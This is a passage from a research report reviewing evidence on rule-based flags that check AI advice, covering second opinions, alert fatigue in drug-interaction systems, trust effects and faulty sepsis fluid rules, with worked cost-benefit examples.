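The nurse also used a fixed script to try to change each doctor's mind after one of the two unsafe recommendations. Only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed a recommendation they had decided to stop. A warning may therefore fail if a colleague argues against it, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

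### A second opinion beside the advice

To someone who can't check a rule, a flag is much like a second opinion that disagrees with the AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions on a task that needs no expertise. In their first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave its answer for each review and was right on 15.

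One group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw another worker's answer, without reasons. The researchers had collected these answers earlier and chose workers who agreed with the AI often (77% of the time), about half the time (51%) or rarely (30%).

In all three groups with second opinions, people accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Over-reliance fell more than under-reliance rose, and it fell most with the workers who rarely agreed with the AI. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

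This can happen because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Suppose a second opinion lowers a person's acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points and of correct advice by 4 points. Over 20 reviews, 5 with wrong advice and 15 with correct advice, that prevents an average of 0.6 errors (12% of 5) and causes 0.6 new ones (4% of 15).

The design also limited how useful the disagreements could be. The AI was wrong on only 25% of the reviews, while the workers who rarely agreed with it gave a different answer on 70%, so at most 36% of their disagreements (25 out of 70) could point to wrong advice. For the workers who agreed about half the time, the maximum was 51%. Lu and colleagues conclude that frequent disagreement with correct advice is a main reason second opinions helped so little. Rules that often flag correct advice would probably cause the same problem.

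A second experiment, with 516 people, labelled the second opinion as coming from either other workers or another AI model. The effects were similar, so the content of the opinion mattered more than its stated source. If the same is true of flags, the words "expert rule" will have little effect by themselves, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that label.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because participants chose whether to ask. The researchers compared those who asked with similar people in the control group, but the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

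RuleEdit's flags reduced both kinds of mistake, which is a better result than any of these. The rules may have been more accurate than the online workers, and the rules also gave a reason that participants could check against the video. The participants also knew more about the task and had already given their own grade. Any of these factors could explain the difference.

### When parts of the advice disagree

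Agreement can also influence people, even when it doesn't indicate whether the advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each car in three separate requests, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. The answer based on both served as its advice.

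Half the participants saw only this overall advice. The other half also saw the two partial answers, which agreed for half of the cars and conflicted for the rest. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether the partial answers agreed or conflicted, which meant that a conflict did not make an error more likely.

| | Overall advice only | With partial answers |
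|---|---|---|
| **Partial answers agree** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Partial answers conflict** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing a conflict made almost no difference to whether participants accepted the advice, but seeing agreement made them accept more of it, including the wrong advice. They lost nothing by ignoring conflicts, because the conflicts carried no information. But they had no way to know that, and couldn't learn it during the experiment because they didn't find out whether their answers were right.

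The results leave open whether people would respond to a conflict that predicted errors. Lu and colleagues' participants reacted to disagreement even when most of it was misleading. One possible reason for the contrast is that the second opinion in that study came from outside the AI, while the car-price advice already took both the photographs and the specifications into account. A rule flag is more like the outside opinion.

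The finding about agreement matters for errors that the rules miss, because users who take a missing flag as a sign that the advice is correct may check it less carefully than they would without any rules. Suppose a model gives 200 pieces of wrong advice, and users without flags reject 80 of them (40%). With flags, they reject 70% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the unflagged ones.

| Errors that the rules flag | Flagged errors rejected | Unflagged errors rejected | Total rejected |
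|---|---|---|---|
| 170 of 200 | 119 | 6 | 125 |
| 100 of 200 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 60 of 200 | 42 | 28 | 70 |

In the last row, users reject less wrong advice than they did without flags, even though they respond well to every flag they see. With these invented rates, the rules have to flag more than 40% of the errors to help. A study would have to report flagged and unflagged errors separately to show whether this happens in practice. Lee and Teo don't do this, so we can't tell how much of the wrong advice their participants still accepted (38%) had been flagged.

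Agreement is especially misleading when the sources aren't independent. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count. In RuleEdit, three rules that agree with the network may look like three independent confirmations, but they all rely on the same camera.

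### Which users and which displays?

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest but not prove why some displays work better than others. Guerlain and colleagues' older study of blood-bank technologists also belongs in the comparison, because its critiquing program flagged people's mistakes.

| Experiment | Users | Judged first? | Reason for the objection | Result |
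|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Teo | Therapists and novices | Yes | A table of rules | Less over-reliance and less under-reliance |
| Guerlain and colleagues | Medical technologists | Yes | A critique of the user's own work | Fewer misdiagnoses than with no decision support |
| Lu and colleagues | Online workers | No | None | Less over-reliance, more under-reliance |
| Mishra and colleagues | People with experience of buying or judging used cars | No | A text explanation for half the participants | No response to conflict; agreement increased acceptance |

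In the two studies where people clearly did better, health workers or students formed their own answer first and then received a specific objection. The antibody study didn't test a check on AI advice, though, because its critiques were about the technologists' own answers.

Expertise alone doesn't seem to decide whether flags work. In RuleEdit, both therapists and novices made more accurate decisions with flags. In the intensive care study, which had no flags, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior doctors 79%, a difference that was not significant. In the car study, however, people who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice more often. Knowledge of the field probably helps most in deciding whether an objection applies to a particular case, but none of these studies measured that separately.

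*Judging first* gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but it isn't enough by itself. Lee and Teo's participants gave their own grade first in both conditions, and without flags they still accepted 58% of the wrong advice. Judging first may also make people stick to their own view. Jussupow and colleagues' novice physicians ignored the AI more often when they saw the scan and measurements before its advice.

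*Showing a reason* has had mixed results. In the car study, written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. People accepted more correct advice (74.6%, compared with 69.9% without explanations), but the share of wrong advice they rejected didn't change significantly (37.7% and 40.0%). Adding an explanation to each partial answer didn't make the partial answers work significantly better. Mishra and colleagues also cite work by Reingold and colleagues in which adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

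The explanations in the car study may have failed to help with conflicts because neither covered why the answers differed. One described the car's condition in the photographs, and the other described its specifications. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself. In RuleEdit, a message might tell the therapist that the network's grade was high because the elbow bends normally, while the rule's grade was low because the wrist stops 20 cm from the head. The therapist would then know which part of the movement to watch.

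### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (2024), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. As Mishra and colleagues describe the argument, information about an AI's answer is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject that answer, which may explain why many explanations fail.

A person can reject wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice only if they have information that differs between the two. The AI's explanation often doesn't give them that information, because the AI can explain a wrong answer just as convincingly. Suppose an AI says that a car is overpriced because of its high mileage. The buyer can confirm the mileage but still doesn't know whether the price is too high. If the AI says that a bill is wrong because its items add up to £90, not £100, the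 customer can add them up to find out whether the AI is right.

Some evidence fits this argument. The car study's explanations added no new facts about the cars, and they didn't help people catch errors. Mishra and colleagues also review an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Readers can notice these inconsistencies without knowing the right answer.

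Rule flags meet Fok and Weld's condition only partly, and some do so better than others.

| Flag | What the user can check | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The wrist stops too far from the head | The wrist's position in the video | Whether the distance justifies a lower grade |
| 2,000 mg of metformin a day is above the limit for an eGFR of 38 | The dose and the test result | Whether the limit suits this patient |
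| Blood pressure is below 55 and the advice is almost no treatment | The blood pressure and the dose | Whether to treat, and with how much |
| The camera lost sight of the wrist | The recording | The whole grade |

In the first three rows, the user can quickly check whether the rule applies, which a bare second opinion doesn't offer. This check also helps the user spot a false flag caused by a bad measurement, but confirming that the rule applies doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. In the last row, the flag shows only that the network lacked information it needed, so the therapist has to grade the movement from the video without help from the rule.

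The wrist rule comes closest to meeting the condition because a therapist can see the relevant evidence and knows how to judge it. This may be why flags worked well in RuleEdit, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation because everyone who saw flags also had the rules and the video to check them against. Lee and Teo also don't report whether participants replayed the video after a flag or simply adopted the grade that the rules gave. Participants who simply adopted the grade would benefit from accurate rules but would follow inaccurate ones just as readily.

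When no flag appears, the user has nothing specific to check. The screen can help by listing the rules the software applied. For example, a therapist who sees that the software checked the wrist but not the trunk knows to watch for the patient leaning.

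## What do flags cost in workload and trust?

Every flag takes time to read and check, and after a long run of false flags people may start to ignore the true ones. The experiment by Lee and Teo doesn't show how large these effects are, because although participants filled in questionnaires at the end, the published results include nothing on workload, time or trust. No other study of rule flags on AI advice seems to have reported these either.

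Participants changed their initial grade in 35% of cases without flags and 27% with them, a difference that could be chance (p < 0.1). So the flags don't seem to have caused more second-guessing. But this is only indirect evidence about workload, because a therapist may have spent time studying the rules before keeping a grade.

All the other evidence comes from related systems, mainly drug alerts, alarms and experiments in which an AI corrects a human expert.

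### How often do clinicians override drug alerts?

Many hospitals use prescribing software that checks orders against rules. If a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding is like accepting an AI model's advice despite a flag, except that the alert is about the doctor's own order. People may give up a model's advice more readily than their own decision, so they could override flags on that advice less often than doctors override drug alerts.

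*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but an earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found similar rates.

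Overriding an alert can be right, because the alert may be false or the doctor may already plan to monitor the patient. The earlier review also collected judgements of whether overrides were appropriate. The ranges run from the lowest study result to the highest.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
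| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The ranges are too wide for a single figure for "justified overrides" to mean much. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the spread probably comes from differences between the alert systems, the patients and the criteria.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, a higher rate than in most studies. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of those overrides (68%) appropriate. The other 158 (32%) put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

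The override rate, or the share of flagged advice that users reject, can't show on its own whether users respond well to flags. Suppose an AI's advice is flagged 100 times and is wrong in 15 of those cases. Two users who each reject the advice 20 times have the same override rate, even if one rejects all 15 wrong recommendations and the other rejects none of them.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Flags overridden |
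|---|---|---|---|
| User who checks each flag | 15 of 15 | 5 of 85 | 80% |
| User who rejects advice at random | 3 of 15 | 17 of 85 | 80% |

Both users override 80% of the flags, but the first catches every flagged error and the second catches a fifth of them.

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of *alert fatigue*, where people stop paying proper attention to alerts because they see too many irrelevant ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue and only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate.

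Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should affect all types of alert similarly. They cite a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides in total. Clinicians may have misjudged how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have been badly designed. If so, showing fewer alerts might do little good, but stating the danger more clearly could help.

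Ray and colleagues recommend detecting fatigue by looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For rule flags, a clinic could track how often therapists reject flagged advice that is wrong. If that share fell from 70% in the first month to 45% six months later, and the flags were still as precise, fatigue would be a plausible explanation. The clinic would need correct grades for a sample of cases, because its override log wouldn't show which advice was wrong.

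### What reduces the burden?

One common remedy is to sort alerts by severity and interrupt the doctor only for the most serious. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviews this and other designs, such as sending certain alerts to pharmacists instead of doctors.

Severity tiers don't guarantee that the remaining alerts are useful. At a large teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. An interaction rated severe for the harm it could do may still be very unlikely in a particular patient.

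A single combination of two kinds of drug that prevent blood clots caused 49.8% of that hospital's alerts. The software also checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not use relevant test results, such as heart measurements from an ECG. Fixing a few rules could therefore remove more false alerts than adding a new severity scale would.

Clinicians may respond better to rules that take more account of the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 96% of the remaining 949. Perhaps they saw less danger in a drug that the patient had already tolerated. If they were right,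 the rule needs an exception for those patients, but acceptance figures can't show whether they were right.

Override logs can help developers find such exceptions. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, analysed nearly 3 million alerts from two years at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians had accepted only 12.3% of them. The researchers looked for exceptions in four steps:

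1. They trained models to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert, using information available before it appeared, such as the patient's diagnoses and the clinician's department.
2. Software extracted if-then rules that described when acceptance was unlikely.
3. They turned each rule into a suggestion, such as not showing a warning about painkillers in pregnancy on the postpartum ward, where patients have already given birth.
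4. They compared the suggestions with changes the hospital had made to its alerts, and asked clinicians about others.

Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had made, and clinicians endorsed another 20. Those 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. This estimate comes from past records, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would have paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

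A higher acceptance rate wouldn't prove that they had. The largest reduction was in reminders to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed. Removing about 139,000 of these would have raised the acceptance rate from 25% to 38%, but only because clinicians had accepted almost none of the ones removed. The number accepted would have stayed at roughly 100,000.

Some suggestions would have been dangerous. Staff in one psychiatric department rarely accepted an alert about patients at risk of suicide, so the software suggested hiding it from them. Clinicians said that the department did not affect whether the alert was appropriate, and that the staff might need retraining. A hospital committee also kept an alert about opioid overdose, despite its low acceptance when prescriptions were refilled, because state law strongly encourages doctors to offer an antidote.

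The same caution applies to rule flags. If therapists keep dismissing the wrist flag for patients in wheelchairs, the rule may not suit those patients, or the therapists may be overlooking an impairment. Someone has to review the videos before changing the rule.

Asking users why they overrode a flag adds to their work, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown that required reasons, severity tiers and software that learns which alerts to hide are all feasible, but this is weak evidence that they would help at other hospitals.

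Alerts can help even when people override most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that drug-related decision support reduces medication errors, and that improved or targeted versions reduce both errors and harm from drugs. A few prevented errors can justify many overrides, depending on how much harm each error would cause and how long each alert takes to dismiss.

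### Acting on flags and relying on silence

*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people can trust a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when it warns, and *reliance* is relaxing when it doesn't. This report uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting wrong advice, so "acting on flags" and "relying on silence" are clearer names here.

False flags should damage people's trust in flags and give them a reason to stop acting on them, while missed errors should damage their trust in unflagged advice and give them a reason to check everything themselves.

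In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), participants flew a simulated drone and searched for targets while an automated aid warned them of system failures. Participants handled system failures less well when the aid gave false alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks, which is consistent with their spending more time watching the gauges.

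The two kinds of trust aren't fully separate, though. In a later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms reduced both, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance on silence. If the same is true of rule flags, a rule with many false flags could lead therapists to spend more time on unflagged grades as well.

False alarms have also caused problems on hospital wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and others switched them off. These alarms can sound at any time and interrupt other work, whereas a rule flag appears when the user is already making the decision. A flag may therefore be less disruptive than an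 alarm with the same precision.

Missed errors can be harder to discover with rule flags. The drone operators could look at a gauge and see that the aid had missed a failure, but a therapist who accepts a wrong grade with no flag may never discover the mistake, and so has no reason to trust unflagged advice less. The therapist may come to treat such advice as approved, even though the rules have only failed to find a problem. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* lists overdependence on alerts among the unintended effects of decision support.

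A check that produces fewer flags can make this worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 100 shared errors cut the number of flags from 290 to 150 but made unflagged advice nearly three times as likely to be wrong. Users who see fewer flags may also trust unflagged advice more.

### What happens to trust when a check finds an error?

Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of visible corrections on trust in the adviser and the checker. In both experiments, an AI checked a human expert, so they are only indirect evidence about rules that check an AI.

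In the first study, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. The adviser either made no mistake or failed to notice an invalid course. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check the plan, and some had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Everyone received a valid schedule in the end.

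Participants trusted advisers less after they made an error, and were less willing to use them again, even though the final schedule was correct. But they didn't trust the AI more for correcting the error. Trust in the adviser fell least with automatic monitoring and most when the adviser worked alone, but the difference was not significant.

The second experiment, also by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), used a higher-stakes medical setting. The 166 participants imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician either succeeded at once or had to repeat part of the scan. As before, some technicians worked without AI, some asked it for help, and some had automatic monitoring.

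When the researchers combined the two experiments, they found that mistakes by the human expert lowered all eight ratings of the expert that the experiments shared. These mistakes had much less effect on trust in the AI, and their effect on trust in the human and AI as a team was not significant. In the medical experiment, participants also rated technicians with automatic monitoring as more expert than those who worked alone or asked for help. How a check is built into the work can therefore affect how people see the expert, at least in some fields.

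In a rule-based check, the model corresponds to the human adviser and the rules correspond to the AI. If the same pattern held, each flag would lower trust in the model without raising trust in the rules. That would be reasonable when the flag is right, but a false flag would lower trust in the model for an error it hadn't made. Kim and colleagues didn't test the effect of false flags, because every correction in their experiments was justified.

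The pattern may also not hold here. People may judge a network's mistakes differently from a person's, and a therapist can replay the video to check the advice, whereas the participants in these experiments didn't know enough to judge the expert's work themselves. Lee and Teo's participants accepted more of the network's correct advice when they had flags, which would be surprising if the flags had reduced their trust in all of its advice.

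### Why rated trust can differ from behaviour

Both experiments by Kim and colleagues measured what people said about trust and future use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people followed an AI's advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot that argued for a set answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, always wrong or, in some of the experiments, right half the time. The fifth conversation tested how much that record affected the chatbot's influence.

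When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants were no more likely to follow the chatbot that had been accurate. Participants tended to follow the chatbot from the start and became more cautious only after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

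A flag doesn't reveal the correct answer, so it isn't feedback of this kind. A therapist who never learns the correct grade may not be able to tell a rule with 59% precision from one with 15%, and could trust them equally. A clinic could show the rule's record beside the flag, for example "wrong advice in 59 of the last 100 flagged cases". Jones and colleagues didn't test such a display, but it would give the therapist some of the information that mattered in their experiments.

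People's opinions of alerts can also differ widely from how they act on them. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that health professionals generally favour drug–drug interaction alerts, yet override up to 90% of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. That system would score well on a questionnaire that asked only about fatigue.

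*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts disagreed with an AI's assessments of teaching videos and how often they revised their own ratings after seeing them. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could often tell the two apart. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Their revisions alone would suggest that they had hardly noticed the errors. An expert who spots a wrong assessment may have good reason to leave their own rating unchanged, so a study has to record both the expert's opinion of the advice and their ratings before and after seeing it.

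### When is a flag worth showing?

A designer can weigh these costs against the errors that a flag prevents. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the precision of the flag, the chance that the flagged advice is wrong.
- *r* is how much the flag raises the user's chance of rejecting wrong advice.
- *q* is how much the flag raises the user's chance of rejecting correct advice.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision.
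- *c* is the cost of checking the flag.

If the advice is wrong, the flag saves *r* × *L* on average. If the advice is correct, the flag causes an average loss of *q* × *L*. The user pays *c* either way, so:

net benefit per flag = *p r L* − (1 − *p*) *q L* − *c*

Assume that a flag raises the chance of rejection by 50 percentage points for wrong advice (*r* = 0.5) and by 10 points for correct advice (*q* = 0.1). In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, precision was 59% with a model that was right 80% of the time, and 15% with one that was right 97% of the time. Before the cost of checking, the benefits are:

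- at 59% precision: 0.59 × 0.5*L* − 0.41 × 0.1*L* = about +0.25*L*
- at 15% precision: 0.15 × 0.5*L* − 0.85 × 0.1*L* = about −0.01*L*

Flags on the more accurate model therefore do slightly more harm than good, even if checking them takes no time. A flag is worth showing only if its precision is above this level:

*p* > (*q* + *c* / *L*) / (*r* + *q*)

If checking a flag takes no time, the minimum is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If a therapist needs 3 minutes to check a flag and a wrong grade wastes an hour, checking takes 0.05*L* and the minimum rises to 25%.

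Checking flags takes more time per error caught with the stronger model. The 290 flags on the weaker model take 14.5 hours to check and lead therapists to reject 85 more pieces of wrong advice, about 10 minutes each. The 171 flags on the stronger model take about 8.5 hours and lead to only 13 more rejections of wrong advice, about 40 minutes each. These flags also lead therapists to reject about 15 more pieces of correct advice.

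So far, both kinds of mistake have counted as equally harmful, but often one is worse. Suppose a grade decides whether a patient can safely go home, so accepting a wrong "normal" does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The formula can use a separate loss for each kind of mistake. In this table, a loss of 1 is the harm from an ordinary wrong grade, and checking adds a loss of 0.05.

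| Flag | Precision | Loss from accepting wrong advice | Loss from rejecting correct advice | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade that decides whether a patient goes home | 15% | 10 | 1 | +0.62 |
| Routine grade, strong rule | 59% | 1 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Routine grade, weaker rule | 30% | 1 | 1 | +0.03 |
| Routine grade, poor rule | 15% | 1 | 1 | −0.06 |

The flag about going home belongs at the top of the screen, although 85% of such flags are false. The strong rule's flag can appear beside the grade. The weaker rule's flag is barely worth the time, so it might work better as a small mark that the therapist can open. The poor rule's flag should stay hidden unless the developers can improve the rule.

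Calculating this for each rule is important because an average can hide a useful rule among poor ones. Of the 171 flags on the stronger model, about 26 are correct. Suppose one rule produces 80 of the flags and only 2 of those are correct, just as a single drug combination caused half of the hospital's alerts. If the developers switch off that rule, 91 flags remain, and 24 (26%) are correct. The total benefit before accounting for checking rises from about −1.5*L* to +5.3*L*, and the therapist has 80 fewer flags to check.

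The software should still record hidden mismatches so that developers can measure precision again after updating the model. A hidden flag could become worth showing if the new model makes more of the errors that the flag is meant to catch.

The values of *r* and *q* are the hardest to find. They can't be calculated from Lee and Teo's published rejection rates, which combine flagged and unflagged advice, or from an override log, which doesn't record what users would have decided without the flag. A developer could estimate them by hiding a random sample of flags on low-risk cases and comparing how often users reject wrong and correct advice with and without a flag.

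Both values may also change over time. If false flags wear down users' attention until *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the benefit at 59% precision drops from about 0.25*L* to 0.08*L* with the same rules, before accounting for checking. Removing poor rules could then also make people more likely to act on flags from good ones. The drug-alert studies don't establish how large that effect is.

The formula also leaves out cases without a flag. Suppose silence makes users 5 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 20 points more likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose also that accepting wrong advice costs 10 and rejecting correct advice costs 1. For 1,000 cases and the model that is right 80% of the time, the benefits before checking are:

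| | Independent errors | 100 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a flag | +838 | +495 |
| Cases without a flag | −26 | −163 |
| Total | +812 | +332 |

Relying on the absence of a flag takes away only 3% of the flags' benefit when errors are independent, but a third when there are 100 shared errors. A rule based on different evidence, such as a therapist's own measurement instead of the camera's record, might recover some of that loss.

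## What happens when the rule is wrong and the model is right?

A faulty rule produces the same false flag for every patient it misjudges, so doctors who trust the rule will keep rejecting the same good advice. These flags add to the false ones that even sound rules produce when a model is very accurate. Most of the documented examples come from sepsis, because doctors have argued for more than twenty years about how much fluid to give.

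### How rules fail

*The guideline is out of date.* In 2001, a trial at one hospital reported far fewer deaths from severe sepsis when staff gave early treatment to reach fixed targets, including a central venous pressure of 8 to 12. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international sepsis guidelines, adopted this approach and kept it until 2016, according to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. By then, three trials with about 4,200 patients had found no benefit over usual care. In the largest, 18.6% of patients treated to the targets died within 90 days, compared with 18.8% of those given usual care. A rule written from the guideline in 2010 would have conflicted with any advice that left out the targets.

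A rule can also go out of date when a guideline weakens a recommendation but keeps the same number. *2023 Update on Sepsis and Septic Shock in Adult Patients* notes that the Campaign once strongly recommended at least 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight within three hours, but now only suggests it. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) say only that some patients need that much. A program that still requires 30 mL/kg is stricter than the Campaign's current guideline.

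A rule can be wrong because the patient is an exception to it. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review about patients with heart failure, criticises the 30 mL/kg recommendation for making no distinction for people whose bodies already hold too much fluid. A rule can also use the wrong weight for patients with obesity. The Campaign's 2026 guidelines tell doctors to use adjusted or ideal weight when a patient's body mass index is above 30. For a man who weighs 120 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg, the suggested minimum is 2,100 mL by ideal weight, but a rule that uses his recorded weight would require 3,600 mL and flag the lower dose.

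Some exceptions are never entered in the patient's record. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that electronic records can't capture all the fluid a patient loses. A model may therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is waterlogged. A rule that uses the same record lacks the same information.

Experts disagree about how much fluid to give adults with sepsis. *Recommendations for fluid management of adults with sepsis in sub-Saharan Africa* compared guidelines from several organisations. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended starting with two rapid 500 mL doses, while the World Health Organization allowed up to 60 mL/kg in the first two hours. For a 70 kg adult, that is an initial 1 litre compared with up to 4.2 litres. Which AI advice a hospital's system flagged would depend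 heavily on the guideline the hospital had chosen.

*Two rules conflict.* Araghi (2026), in *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, compares the Campaign's suggestion of "at least" 30 mL/kg with the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's suggestion of "up to" 30 mL/kg. If a hospital used both as rules, the only dose that would not be flagged for a 70 kg patient would be exactly 2,100 mL. *Fluids in sepsis* nevertheless calls the two guidelines broadly concordant. Both are weak recommendations that tell doctors to reassess the patient and adjust the treatment, so a doctor can follow both. They conflict when someone turns them into strict rules and leaves out the advice to reassess and adjust.

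*The threshold came from other data.* Lee and Teo's cut-offs for the wrist come from 25 people recorded with one type of camera, and may not suit another clinic. The closest documented example in sepsis is of a treatment plan rather than a learned threshold. In a trial in Zambia that Araghi reviews, 48.1% of patients given about 3.5 litres of fluid over six hours died in hospital, compared with 33.0% of those given usual care. Araghi concludes that large volumes are especially harmful where ventilators and vasopressors are scarce. A minimum-fluid rule from a well-equipped hospital could therefore lead doctors in a hospital with fewer resources to give a dangerous dose.

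### Will rules block a model's improvements?

Hospitals may want a model because it could treat patients better than doctors do now. To do that, it has to depart from current practice in at least some cases. Rules that encode current practice will flag all of those departures, including the improvements.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis model described earlier, doesn't aim for a fixed blood pressure. This may be an advantage, since Habli and colleagues report growing evidence that a single target doesn't suit everyone with sepsis. A rule that enforced the traditional target of 65 would still flag the model's departures from it as conflicts.

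Suppose a model gives advice on 1,000 patients and departs from the guideline for 100 of them. Its advice is better than the guideline's for 70 of those patients and worse for 30, by the same amount each time. The checker flags all 100, so its flags have a precision of 30%.

| What the doctor does | Patients better off than under the guideline | Patients worse off | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the advice | 70 | 30 | +40 |
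| Rejects half the flagged advice at random | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Rejects all the flagged advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects only the harmful advice | 70 | 0 | +70 |

A doctor who always follows the rules gets no benefit from the model. To do better than accepting all of the model's advice, the doctor has to distinguish harmful departures from helpful ones. The flag doesn't help, because in all 100 cases it shows only that the dose differs from the guideline.

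A disputed rule can also produce many flags. In *Fluid Resuscitation and Initial Management in Patients Presenting with Sepsis*, a study of patients on general wards, only 12% received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid. A rule requiring that minimum would have flagged the other 88%. The study found no difference in deaths in intensive care between the two groups. It wasn't a randomised trial, so it can't show that the lower doses were just as good, but it shows how much a rule can differ from what doctors do.

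The objection depends on the model really being better than the rule, which is hard to establish. When Habli and colleagues wrote about the AI Clinician in 2020, its developers had tested it only on past records, without anyone following its advice. A model may depart from a guideline because the treatment it recommends is better or because its data are misleading. Festor and colleagues note that judging safety is especially hard when the best decision is unclear and a model might surpass standard care. Without a trial, nobody knows whether better treatment or misleading data is the more common reason for a conflict.

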